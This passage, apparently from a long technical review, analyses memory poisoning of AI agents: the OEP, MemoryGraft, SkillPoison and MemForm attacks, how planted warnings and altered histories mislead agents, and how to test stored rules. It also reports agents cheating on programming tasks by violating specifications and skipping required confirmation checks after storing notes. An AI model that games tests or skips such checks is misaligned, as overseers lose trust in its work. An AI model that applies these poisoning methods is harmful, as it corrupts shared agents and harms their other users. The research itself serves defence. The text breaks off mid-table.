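If the harm needs both entries, removing either one has the same effect as removing both, so $\Omega$ equals $\Delta_{AB}$. If the entries act independently, $\Omega$ is zero. In the combination cases, the interaction $\Omega$ averaged 0.18 and the effect of removing the whole group averaged 0.48, so the entries partly depended on each other. Removing the whole group corrected 89% of the wrong answers. The researchers knew which entries to remove, but an operator with a real store would not.

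### Tests on the newest models

Developers of the leading models appear to have published no memory-poisoning results in their system cards, the capability and safety reports that accompany a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, summarises tests of malicious use, influence campaigns and prompt injection. The summary for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers the same topics, and Anthropic there calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card section by section and has a heading for prompt injection in agents but none for memory. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports few failures against attacks made directly through chat and more against those made through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection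 Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A summary or review can leave out a smaller test, so an assessor should still search the model's full card.

Prompt injection results are a poor guide to how planted text affects later sessions. In the MemoryDojo stress test, GPT-5.4-mini followed the planted text in the session where it first appeared in 48–72% of runs, against 4–26% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In later sessions, however, the text reached a larger share of tasks with Luna on four of the five memory systems. On Letta, it reached 46% of tasks with Luna and 5% with GPT-5.4-mini, even though the system retrieved the text more often with GPT-5.4-mini. Yang and colleagues had tuned the text against Luna, which probably explains some of the reversal.

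Results for one model don't carry over directly to another. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the tuned text for every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them. With all four models, Graphiti had the lowest share of tasks reached, from 0.3% to 9%, so the choice of memory system looks like a more dependable protection than the choice of model. None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. An operator who wants a figure for those models will have to test them with the memory system and kind of history the agent will have when deployed.

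## Checking whether a correct experience holds for other tasks

In the tests so far, an attacker planted false or hostile content. But a lesson from an agent's own successful work can also mislead it, as the online shop's rule about damaged items would if the item were an expensive laptop. The OEP and MemForm attacks exploit such lessons, but operators need to check these lessons even when they have kept outsiders away from an agent's memory.

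### Local correctness and transfer

An experience is locally correct if its solution was right for the task in which it arose. Its transfer is the success of the same method on other tasks. Wang and colleagues give a short formula for each, shown here in slightly different notation. Let $t_0$ be the original task, $s$ the solution, and $C$ a check that returns 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. Let $D$ be the ordinary run of tasks the agent receives, and let $S(t, m)$ be 1 if method $m$ succeeds on task $t$ and 0 if it fails. Then

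$$\text{locally correct: } C(t_0, s) = 1, \qquad \text{transfer: } T(m) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}[S(t, m)].$$

$T(m)$ is the method's expected success rate over ordinary tasks. An agent can often check local correctness as soon as a task ends, and some agents, such as the shopping agent in the MINJA tests, store only the tasks that pass. Transfer is harder to check because it depends mostly on tasks the agent hasn't seen yet.

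How well an entry must transfer depends on how the agent would do without it. A method that works on 60% of tasks helps an agent that would otherwise solve 40% of them and harms one that would solve 80%. An entry that loads automatically has to suit every task, while a searchable one only has to suit the tasks where a search returns it.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) distinguishes two points at which an agent can overgeneralize a lesson. If the shop's note covers all damaged items, although the only evidence came from a cheap mug, the agent made the error when writing the note. If the note covers only cheap items but the agent applies it to a laptop, the agent made the error when reading it. Better notes would fix only the writing error. A raw transcript records only what happened, so its scope can't be too broad, and any misuse of it is a reading error.

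### Why a lesson fails on other tasks

When an agent consolidates a lesson into memory, it can drop the conditions under which the lesson held. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, traced one such loss in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent is the customer. The agent had to click "Back to Search" before starting a new search from a results page. It forgot, got an error, clicked the button and carried on. Its reflection stated the rule correctly, but it then stored an instruction to click the button whenever it was on a results page, and following that instruction would prevent it from ever opening a product.

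Human annotators found distortions of this kind in 20–35% of the memory updates they reviewed, depending on the agent and the test. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives a similar example from ScienceWorld, a simulated school science lab, where a memory recommended heat sources for every task that involved changing a substance's state, including freezing.

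An agent can also credit the wrong step. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents control with text commands, one agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent its first 20 steps searching ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there to look for the lamp, and ran out of steps. It then stored a lesson that described the exhaustive search as a successful strategy. Zhao and colleagues found that 20–44% of the reviewed updates credited unhelpful steps. All of these updates came from failed tasks. The same mistake may be harder to notice after a success, because a good result can make every step seem useful.

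Retrieval adds its own errors, because tasks that look alike may need opposite actions. In *STRATA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that instructions for heating a substance and for cooling it have very similar embeddings. They report that one existing agent, using its built-in memory, scored −100 on a group of ScienceWorld tasks that an agent without memory solved. Their own system links procedures with opposite actions, so that retrieving one also retrieves a warning about the other. This raised its ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7. However, the test had only 23 tasks, and the system recognises only two pairs of opposites, heating/cooling and creating/deleting. It wouldn't distinguish a mug from a laptop, because the shop's rule proposes the same action for both.

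### When recent tasks are a poor sample

Every stored record can be accurate and the agent can still draw the wrong conclusion, if the tasks it learned from were unusual. Suppose that a method always works on a rare kind of task, which makes up 2% of the total, and works 5% of the time on everything else. Its true success rate is

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.069,$$

or 6.9%. Now suppose that six of the last ten tasks were of the rare kind. The method's expected success rate in that window is

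$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.62,$$

or 62%, nine times the true rate. An agent that reflects on those ten tasks would have good reason to adopt the method, and it would then fail on more than nine tasks in ten.

A window like this would come up about once in 80 million if tasks arrived independently, but real tasks come in clusters. For example, a careless courier might break one supplier's cheap mugs all week, and the agent might consolidate its notes that Friday. Wang and colleagues also describe the risk that an agent that sees only a narrow set of cases will take success there as proof that a method works generally. Storing only successful tasks makes the problem worse, because the method's failures never reach memory and its record looks perfect whatever its true success rate.

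Retrieval could in principle make the method safe by returning it only for the rare tasks, where it always works, but the retrieval would have to be very accurate. Suppose the search returns the method for every rare task and for only 10% of the others. Because the others are so much more common, they would still account for 83% of retrievals, and the method would succeed in only 21% of the cases where it was retrieved.

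A correct experience can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested what happens when something an agent learned in an earlier task, such as the name of a field, changes before the final task. The final tasks depended on the earlier ones, and agents succeeded 3–10% of the time without experience from those tasks and 97–100% of the time with valid experience. With out-of-date experience, they succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Out-of-date experience was therefore better than none, but it helped less as it accumulated, perhaps because each repetition made the old usage look better established.

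### Agents copy what they retrieve

A lesson that transfers poorly can do damage because agents often follow it instead of treating it as one suggestion among many. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the health-records and driving agents that AgentPoison attacked, and a third agent that detects intrusions on networks of connected devices. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually closely resembled the stored output too, which they call experience-following. This is useful when the stored output suits the new task, but it also carries mistakes forward. When they added errors to the driving agent's initial memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

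Some records were poor guides for later tasks even though the original execution looked correct. To find them, Xiong and colleagues tracked the agent's scores on the tasks for which it retrieved each record. They deleted a record once the agent had retrieved it more than a set number of times and the average score on those tasks was low. Every record had already passed a strict check when the agent stored it, so the deletions test whether passing that check was enough to make a record useful for later tasks.

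| Agent | Success, no deletion | Success, poor guides deleted | Records, no deletion | Records, poor guides deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 38.89% | 42.65% | 1,012 | 784 |
| Driving | 50.94% | 51.81% | 1,178 | 846 |
| Intrusion detection | 63.33% | 67.67% | 860 | 755 |

Every agent did at least slightly better with fewer records. The deleted records resembled the new tasks about as much as the others did, but their outputs were much less like what those tasks needed. But the scoring has to be reliable. In the paper's 2025 version, when a language model with little knowledge of the tasks scored records for both storage and deletion, deleting records lowered the success rates of two of the three agents, one of them from 60.67% to 53.08%.

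Copying can do far more damage than these differences suggest. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 134 ALFWorld tasks with a memory of 252 successful past runs. The system retrieved ten of these runs for each task. The past runs used an older set of commands, some of which had since changed in the household. The agents used two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024.

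| What the agent received | Success, 14B model | Success, 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved memory | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full past runs, unchanged | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Past runs cut to about 2,000 tokens | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full past runs with old commands updated | 82.1% | 88.1% |

With the smaller model, ten successful examples reduced the number of solved tasks from 97 to 27. Updating the old commands changed only 19 of 877 lines and raised the number above 97. Shortening the runs barely helped that model, so the amount of text wasn't its main problem. The larger model regained 11 of its 18 lost points from shortening alone, but this doesn't show that length caused the loss, because shortening also removed many of the old commands.

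The effect also occurred with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose success fell from 78.4% to 59.7% with the unchanged runs. Using memory did not in itself lower success. When Li and colleagues gave the 14B model past runs that used the current commands, its success rose from 72.4% to 79.9%. In ScienceWorld, records of the model's own recent work raised its success from 25.5% to 38.3%.

### A test on the original task can mislead

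In *MemTransfer*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured transfer without outdated commands, attackers or bad examples. They gave a simulated warehouse robot near-perfect demonstrations of 100 navigation tasks, then changed its starting position or blocked an aisle. The same model controlled the robot throughout, and only the form of its memory varied. The robot always saw its last few steps, and the first row of the table shows its results with no other memory.

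| Memory of past demonstrations | Original start | New start | New start, four demonstrations | Same, with a blocked route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 22.3% | 22.3% | 10.0% |
| Full record | 95.3% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 28.0% |
| The part of a record that matches the current view | 100.0% | 51.7% | 66.0% | 37.0% |
| Summary of locations and routes | 43.0% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 17.3% |
| General navigation advice | 15.0% | 19.7% | 17.0% | 4.3% |

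Full records were more than twice as good as summaries from the original start, but the two were about equal from a new start, so testing only the original start would be misleading. A memory that still works after one kind of change may not work after another. Summaries still worked from the new start because the objects were in the same places, but they lost much of their value when an aisle closed, because their descriptions of routes were then partly wrong.

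The full record's success rate fell by half but was still twice the rate with no memory. A memory can therefore transfer poorly without doing harm, and a tester can tell the difference only by including a run without the memory. General advice was the only form that never beat having no memory of past demonstrations, although it might have seemed the safest to reuse.

### Lessons from failures and from successes

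Zhao and colleagues asked whether agents can learn from failures alone. They tested ten language models with three ways of storing lessons. ReasoningBank keeps a growing collection of notes. SkillOpt edits a skill document and keeps a change only if it improves results on a separate set of tasks. Evo-Harness stores general strategies, along with procedures for particular kinds of task. The tests covered household tasks, customer service, shopping and web navigation.

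To find hard tasks, Zhao and colleagues ran each model three times on a pool of candidates and kept only the tasks it failed every time. Each agent started with an empty memory and worked through these tasks, updating its memory only after failures and without seeing scores or correct answers. After each update, it retried the tasks it had just learned from. At intervals, it also attempted a fixed set of unseen tasks with its memory frozen.

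The agents solved some of their failed tasks on the retry but gained little on unseen ones. On the four web-navigation sites, 3.5–15.4% of the retries succeeded, while most agents finished at or below their starting score on unseen tasks. Qwen3.5-4B's success rate on a Reddit-like forum fell from 25.93% to 7.41%. Extending the household test to 800 tasks produced no lasting gain either. Some agents did improve, such as Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.64% to 32.18% in WebShop.

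Individual results are noisy. The forum test had 27 unseen tasks, and the number solved with Qwen3.5-4B fell from seven to two. Some retries would also have succeeded by luck. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 73% chance of failing all three trial runs, in which case the task is selected as hard. The evidence for weak transfer is that the same pattern appears across many models and tests.

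Wrong lessons only partly explain why memory fails on new tasks. Zhao and colleagues removed every memory entry that hadn't passed a manual check and repeated the tests in five configurations: Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank on two benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness on three. The filtering modestly raised recovery of the original tasks in all five, but in four of them the final score on unseen tasks was no better than with no memory. The verified lessons were still tied to the steps and conditions of the tasks they came from.

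Agents that learned from successes transferred their lessons much better, so these results don't justify pessimism about memory in general. Learning from successes gave the best final scores on unseen tasks on all four web-navigation sites, and in WebShop with SkillOpt. Giving agents the official scores for their failures, or extra turns to investigate what went wrong, helped less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that successes help more because they show a complete working procedure, while failures show only what to avoid.

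That may be right, but the successes and failures also came from tasks of different difficulty. The successes came from tasks the model had solved in all three trial runs, and the failures came from tasks it had never solved. The unseen tasks included both easy and hard ones, so failure-only agents had learned from an unusually hard sample, which could explain part of their poor transfer.

A later study without that selection, *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), found that lessons from failures do transfer. It gave agents running on GPT-5.5 a mixed stream of tool-use tasks and drew lessons from good and bad steps within every task, whether or not the task succeeded. Over 720 tasks per condition, the agents answered 68.1% correctly with no memory, 71.0% with lessons from failures, 72.2% with lessons from successes and 73.2% with both. Every kind of memory was significantly better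 than none, but the differences between the kinds could be due to chance. Lessons from failures helped agents more with finding the right tools, and lessons from successes helped them finish in fewer turns.

Lessons can carry over between different kinds of work. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a programming agent memories taken only from other programming benchmarks. With GPT-5-mini, its average score over six benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 56.0% when the memories were general insights and to 53.4% when they were raw records of commands. The useful insights were mostly working habits, such as inspecting code before editing it and testing each change. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains.

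This seems to conflict with the warehouse results, where general advice was the worst form of memory, and with the shop's overbroad rule. The results probably differ because some general advice applies more widely than other advice. Testing a change is good practice in nearly any programming task, so the advice loses little when the agent forgets where it came from. But sending a replacement at once is right only for certain items, so that advice is dangerous if it doesn't say which ones. Kim and colleagues found cases where even remembered testing routines gave the agent false confidence, so it relied on superficial checks and missed the task's requirements.

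### How to test a stored rule

An assessor can test a stored rule by trying it on tasks outside its original conditions and comparing the results with those of the same agent without memory. The online shop's rule came from one case, so the assessor would start with the facts the rule leaves out, such as the mug's low price and its lack of resale value once broken. Changing one fact at a time shows which ones matter. The assessor could try the rule on an expensive vase, a laptop with a repairable hinge, and a customer with a history of suspicious claims. The record of the original case is worth keeping, because without it the assessor has to guess at the conditions.

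The assessor also needs a sample of ordinary tasks, because hand-picked cases can't show how often the rule goes wrong in normal use. Each task should run twice, with the rule and without it, while the rest of the memory stays the same. The assessor should count the tasks that succeed only with the rule separately from those that succeed only without it. In Li and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4-mini, 13 tasks succeeded only with memory and 38 only without it, a net loss of 25 out of 134. An average alone would hide the 13 gains, which might be worth keeping under a narrower rule.

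A few random tasks are enough to catch a very bad rule. The method with a 6.9% success rate would pass three in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. Detecting a smaller harm, such as a drop from 90% to 80%, takes far more tests: roughly 200 tasks in each condition for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, although running the same tasks in both conditions can reduce that number. Random samples can also miss rare, costly cases. If laptops make up 1% of claims, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, so the hand-picked cases are still necessary.

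Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that a rule will transfer. SkillOpt tests every proposed change on separate tasks before accepting it. Zhao and colleagues found that its results on unseen tasks varied less than those of the other two systems, but with Qwen3.5-27B its success on unseen household tasks still declined. Xiong and colleagues tracked what happened each time the agent retrieved an entry, which extends the test into normal use with little extra work. But an entry may score low only because it is retrieved for hard tasks, so the assessor should rerun some of those tasks without the entry before deleting it.

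Many rules that fail need rewriting rather than deletion. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes three runs in which Claude Opus 5 wrote programs to play a game whose horizontal controls reversed from one level to the next. In all three, the agent carried the old direction into a level where it was wrong. In two of them, the agent then rewrote its program so that it had to be given the direction each time, and the agent found the right direction within a few actions on the following level. In the third, the agent replaced the old direction with the new one, and the program was wrong again on the next level. The shop's rule could similarly be rewritten to require the agent to look up the item's price and decide whether the item is worth returning before sending a replacement.

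## When correct experiences are used as poison

The online shop's agent overgeneralized from one cracked mug without anyone misleading it. In OEP, an attack that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, an attacker tries to cause the same mistake on purpose by supplying cases for the agent to learn from. The attacker needs only an ordinary user's access to an agent with a shared memory. When the agent reflects on its recent history, it draws a wrong general rule from those cases, stores it and applies it to other users' tasks.

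OEP's cases are supposed to be correct for their own tasks but transfer poorly to new ones, so an inspector should find no error in any of them, and the harm appears only when the agent writes a rule from them.

### How much accuracy the agents lost

Wang and colleagues tested OEP on 350 school mathematics problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 requests that need software tools. The agent received ten attack cases, consolidated its memory and then worked through the test questions. The attack was meant to cause wrong answers in mathematics and medicine, and unnecessary tool calls that waste the operator's time and money in the tool-use requests.

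The table shows accuracy for two of the three agents. LangChain is a popular open-source library for building agents.

| Agent and subject | No memory | Memory, no attack | Memory after OEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain with GPT-4o, mathematics | 90.57% | 92.86% | 38.57% |
| LangChain with GPT-4o, medicine | 83.71% | 85.71% | 44.86% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, mathematics | 96.00% | 98.86% | 28.57% |
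| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, medicine | 91.71% | 93.14% | 69.43% |

In every row, the attacked agent did much worse than the same agent with no memory. A third, simpler agent had losses similar to LangChain's. Wang and colleagues added a skill to OpenClaw that reflects on each task and stores the lessons, so the OpenClaw results don't describe its own memory.

In tool use, the LangChain agent's average number of steps per request rose from 1.16 to 2.83, and it used 60% more tokens. Its accuracy fell only from 99.12% to 87.72%, so the planted habit usually still led to the right result. The habit did fairly well by Wang and colleagues' own measure of transfer. The harm in these tests was mainly wasted effort, rather than the wrong answers seen in mathematics and medicine. The attack still succeeded 72% of the time after 50 further harmless requests.

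The published ASR is harder to interpret than the accuracy. In mathematics and medicine, it is meant to be the share of questions that the agent gets wrong because of the attack. In medicine it is 52%, or 182 of the 350 questions, but the number of right answers fell by only 143. Both figures could be true only if the attack had also led the agent to correct its answers to 39 of the 50 questions it previously got wrong. That is hard to believe, because the agent got most questions wrong after the attack. The ASR may include questions on which the agent swapped one wrong answer for another, so the loss of accuracy (41 percentage points in medicine and 54 in mathematics) is the safer measure.

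### Warnings did more than correct solutions

Besides a problem and a solution, the full OEP case contains a warning about severe consequences. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the cases to find out which ones mattered. These are the ASRs with GPT-4o:

| What each case contained | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 8.86% | 5.26% | 7.02% |
| Problem and solution | 14.57% | 10.29% | 17.54% |
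| Problem, solution and warning | 59.14% | 52.00% | 71.93% |

The attack succeeded on at most 18% of the test questions without the warnings, and four to five times as often with them. OEP is therefore weak evidence that correct solutions mislead agents, but much better evidence that agents overreact to threats when deciding what to learn.

The warnings seem to have worked mainly by making the agent more likely to write the harmful rule into memory. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the agent's stored lessons contained the intended rule. In mathematics, they did in 19% of cases without the warnings and 77% with them. Dividing the ASR by this share gives about 75% without warnings and 76% with them, so an agent that had stored the rule was about equally likely to go wrong either way. These figures suggest that fear of the consequences adds little to the agent's later decisions,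 although Wang and colleagues argue that it drives them.

Eight of the ten attack cases weren't successes either. They described a standard or inferior method that ended badly, while the other two described the attacker's preferred method working. None of the four examples in the appendix meets the paper's definition of a correct solution, because each presents its solution as a wrong answer or as the cause of a failure.

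The agent's instructions may have strengthened the effect. The model had to act as a safety analyst studying incident records and state the most important principle for avoiding similar failures, which might lead it to turn even a minor mishap into a firm rule. According to the prompts in the appendix, the unattacked agent instead received solved cases as examples to follow, so the two agents' memories differed in form as well as content. The difference in form can't explain the whole loss, because the ASR was still 47% in mathematics, 34% in medicine and 65% in tool use when the attacked agent saw the cases directly, without first condensing them into a rule.

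OEP's success also depended on the mix of cases in the consolidation window, the stretch of history the agent reflects on at one time. The attack had little effect when ordinary cases filled most of the window. Its success rose steeply as the share of attack cases grew, and peaked when the window contained only attack cases. The main results appear to come from such attack-only windows, since the paper mentions only the ten attack cases when describing them. On a busy shared agent, other people's cases would normally dilute the attacker's.

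Harmless sessions can mislead an agent even without warnings or an attacker. In *The Memory Trap*, users told Claude agents during minor coding chores to stop asking for confirmation, and the agents noted this in memory. In later high-stakes tests, agents with these notes acted without a necessary check in 66–81% of episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% with Opus 4.7, compared with under 1% without memory. These notes recorded a user's wishes, while OEP's lessons concern how to solve problems. Developers train models to respect users' wishes, which may be why no threat was needed. The researchers deliberately chose test tasks that the original permission didn't cover, so the rates don't measure how often such mistakes occur in daily use.

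### Imitated successes: MemoryGraft and SkillPoison

Other attacks rely on an agent's tendency to copy what worked before. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) planted records that describe unsafe procedures, such as skipping tests, as proven successes. Unlike OEP's cases, these records are harmful in themselves. The agent retrieves them for similar tasks and imitates them without a trigger. In tests with GPT-4o on an agent from MetaGPT, a software development framework, a few planted records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for ordinary tasks.

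A MemoryGraft attacker only has to supply a document, but the attack works only if the agent runs code it finds in documents, which is a more urgent problem than memory poisoning. When Wang and colleagues reran MemoryGraft on their mathematics questions, its attack success rate (ASR) was 53%, slightly below OEP's 59%.

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an attack that uses only real successes. The attacker chooses which verified successes an agent will turn into skills and can attach notes to them, but can't change what happened in them. This is more access than an ordinary user has. After learning from 15 such successes, two skill-learning systems produced skills that applied a useful habit to tasks where it fails.

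The attack success rate of 95.71% in the abstract is the highest of six main results, and the lowest is 17.86%. The results cover two systems, each run on two tests of sentence meaning and one of writing code. In at least one test, every question was of a kind where the habit misleads, so the rates don't measure how the skill would do on ordinary work.

As with OEP, the text attached to the experiences mattered a great deal. Some notes described how the result would have changed if the agent had acted differently. On one of the sentence tests, removing only those notes lowered the ASR from 74% to 1% with one system and from 71% to 34% with the other. Zhang and colleagues also ran an adapted version of OEP under the same limits, and its ASR was between 0% and 21%. That is close to what Wang and colleagues found without warnings, although it isn't clear whether the adapted version kept the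 warnings.

Some of the comparisons with rival attacks can't be right. Zhang and colleagues report that, on one test, an adapted MemoryGraft reversed 55% of the agent's previously correct answers and left its accuracy at 82%. The agent had answered 92% of the questions correctly before the attack, so reversing 55% of those answers would have cut its accuracy to about 50% or less.

### MemForm: real experiences in an altered history

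OEP and SkillPoison add persuasive text to the experiences, which makes it hard to tell how much the experiences themselves contribute. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, published a benchmark in October that tries to separate the causes. Each case has a clean and an altered version, and the two differ in one planned respect. Two of the five kinds of alteration use false material: a false rule written directly into memory, or fabricated records mixed with real ones. The other three use only experiences that count as authentic in the benchmark's scenarios. In terms of the online shop, they are:

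- **Scope.** The clean history contains cheap mugs, for which an immediate replacement worked, and laptops, for which waiting for the return was right. The altered history has the same number of records, but they favour immediate replacement in both situations.
- **Selection.** Both versions start from the same pool of about nine records, and the agent learns from four of them. In the altered version, those four mostly favour immediate replacement.
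- **Order.** The agent learns from the same six or so records one at a time, but in the altered version the ones that favour immediate replacement come last.

The benchmark has 1,016 cases in fields such as customer support, software development and cloud computing. A language model wrote the scenarios, a fixed program turned them into paired cases, and two reviewers inspected every case. Pan and colleagues didn't select or refine cases based on whether the attack worked. The agent condenses its experiences into a policy of at most 120 words and sees only that policy when it later makes a decision.

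To avoid counting ordinary mistakes as successful attacks, Pan and colleagues use an eligibility rule. Let $B(M, q)$ be the agent's answer to query $q$ with memory $M$. Let $M_c$ be the memory formed from the clean history, $M_p$ the one formed from the altered history, $y_r$ the right action and $y_p$ the wrong action that the alteration favours. A query is eligible if

$$y_r \neq y_p \quad \text{and} \quad B(\emptyset, q) = B(M_c, q) = y_r,$$

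where $\emptyset$ means no memory. The agent must therefore choose the right action both without memory and with clean memory. The ASR is the share of eligible queries for which $B(M_p, q) = y_p$. If the shop's agent would have sent a new laptop immediately even without memory, that query doesn't count. AgentPoison's end-to-end measure lacked a control of this kind, so ordinary wrong answers may have inflated it.

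The next table gives the ASR when the agent chose from three listed actions. The first column covers fabricated records, and the other three cover authentic experiences.

| Model | Fabricated records | Altered scope | Altered selection | Altered order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.1% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2% | 70.4% | 68.9% | 56.8% |
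| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.7% | 62.0% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.8% | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.5% | 71.3% | 84.3% | 95.1% |

Four of the six models went wrong more often with altered scope than with fabricated records. This shows that checking whether each record is true isn't enough. It doesn't prove that authentic records are the greater danger, because the two tests use different histories. When agents answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list, most of the rates for authentic experiences were similar or higher.

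### Right in the old setting, wrong in the new one

With memory formed from an altered-scope history, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the right behaviour on 99.4% of queries within the original conditions but only 26.7% of those outside them. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 100% and 52%. Testing either agent only on the kind of task it had learned from would therefore reveal almost no errors.

In most of these errors, the stored policy itself recommended the wrong action. Pan and colleagues had another model judge which action each policy recommended for each query. Their figures imply that this was true of about 80% of DeepSeek's wrong choices and 89% of Claude's. In the rest, the policy recommended something else or gave no clear advice, and the agent still chose wrongly. Better policies might therefore prevent most of the errors, but probably not all.

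The scope test changes more than scope, because some records in the altered histories also stress how well the favoured action worked and what the downsides of the alternative would have been. This wording is milder than OEP's warnings of disaster, but because those warnings mattered so much in OEP, the wording could explain part of the effect. The selection and order tests are cleaner in this respect because they leave the text of the records unchanged.

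In the selection test, the agent behaved correctly far more often when Pan and colleagues let it learn from the whole pool of records instead of a selected subset. The rate rose from 28.8% to 96.2% of queries with DeepSeek and from 47.6% to 93.7% with Claude. The full pool was also about twice as large, so the extra evidence may have helped, as well as the better balance.

The order of the records affected the agents' behaviour even when it was random. All eligible queries had come out right with the clean order. With the records in random order, DeepSeek kept the right behaviour on 77.5% of these queries and Claude on 83.5%, so random ordering alone caused errors on roughly one query in five. With the deliberately altered order, the figures were 42.1% and 62.4%.

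The design of the memory system explains much of this result. The agent had instructions to keep a single preference for all the records and not to invent conditions that would reconcile them. Each side had three successes, so the latest record often determined which preference the agent kept. When the system gave recent records more weight, the altered order succeeded on 99.3% of queries with DeepSeek and 58.0% with Claude. When it processed all the records together, the rates fell to zero and 1.7%. In a memory that stored each record separately and searched by similarity, storage order made no difference in any of 209 cases.

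### Why MemForm's rates aren't deployment risks

MemForm measures what happens after an attacker has shaped the agent's history, not how hard it would be to shape it. Pan and colleagues showed that someone who controlled only the timing of outside events could produce the altered selections and orders on some memory systems. But they assumed that no other events arrived in between, and that the attacker had complete control over the timing and a ready supply of suitable successes, two things an outsider would rarely have.

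The queries are also designed so that the right action always differs from the one the attacker wants. The rates therefore leave out requests on which a bad rule would do no harm. If the shop's rule fails on 70% of expensive items, and expensive items make up 5% of claims, the rule causes an error in 3.5% of claims.

The eligibility rule further narrows the set of queries used to calculate ASR. When agents answered in their own words, only 57.3% of DeepSeek's queries were eligible on average, mostly because the agent often didn't choose the right action without memory. DeepSeek's ASR averaged 65.0% over eligible queries but 37.2% over all queries that had separate right and wrong actions. The first figure covers only queries the agent could already handle, and the second counts every ineligible query as a failed attack, so neither measures the true risk. The rule also excludes tasks that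 an agent can do only with memory, and those tasks may be the main reason to give it memory.

### Are stronger models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues argue that more capable models are more vulnerable to OEP because they follow instructions better and reflect more carefully on safety. They base this mainly on comparing five models in the same tests.

| Model | Mathematics ASR | Medicine ASR | Tool use ASR |
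|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.57% | 29.71% | 30.70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.14% | 43.71% | 66.67% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.00% | 50.29% | 72.81% |
| GPT-4o | 59.14% | 52.00% | 71.93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.29% | 52.57% | 71.05% |

GPT-4o-mini was clearly the least affected. It stored the harmful rule less often than the other models and was less likely to go wrong after storing it. A weak model may be partly protected because it learns poorly. But the other four models had similar results, and one small model isn't enough to establish a general trend.

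With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, OEP reduced accuracy by 70 percentage points in mathematics and 24 in medicine. With GPT-4o on LangChain, the drops were 54 and 41 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in medicine to OpenClaw's stricter safeguards for critical tasks. That may be correct, but the model and the agent software changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

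MemForm's newer models don't follow a simple trend either. Averaged over all five kinds of alteration, the multiple-choice ASR was 35.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Pan and colleagues warn against reading their results as a safety ranking, because each model has its own set of eligible queries. However, about 98% of multiple-choice queries were eligible for Claude and 96% for Gemini, a difference far too small to explain the gap. With clean memory, every model was wrong on less than 4% of queries, so models that handle the clean cases about equally well can differ widely in how easily an altered history misleads them. MemForm doesn't measure capability separately, so its results don't show that stronger models are safer.

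The SkillPoison tests count against Wang and colleagues' claim. The attack success rate, averaged over the same six combinations of system and test, was 54% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 52% for Qwen3.8-Flash and 32% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the three on the coding questions when there was no attack.

*The Memory Trap* provides the most detailed evidence on how capability matters. It tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6. In one experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests, which was the right thing to do, and kept notes on how they did it. They then faced programming tasks that they could pass only by violating the specification. Among the Sonnet and Opus models, the notes increased cheating more in the stronger ones. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%. But the notes barely affected Fable 5, which belongs to Anthropic's most capable public line.

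Some misleading memories did affect Fable 5. After users described being harmed by uncritical feedback, it wrote notes about wanting rigour, and then reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without memory. Opus 4.8 did so in 46% and Sonnet 5 in 65%. A more capable model may be better both at applying a lesson and at noticing when it doesn't fit. Which ability matters more seems to depend on the task.

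## Choosing defences and reading their test results

A stronger model doesn't reliably keep misleading lessons out of an agent's memory, so operators need other checks. A check can run when text arrives, when the agent decides to store something, when it consolidates experiences into a rule, or when it retrieves an entry and acts on it. The information available at each point limits what a check there can catch.

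| Where the check acts | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
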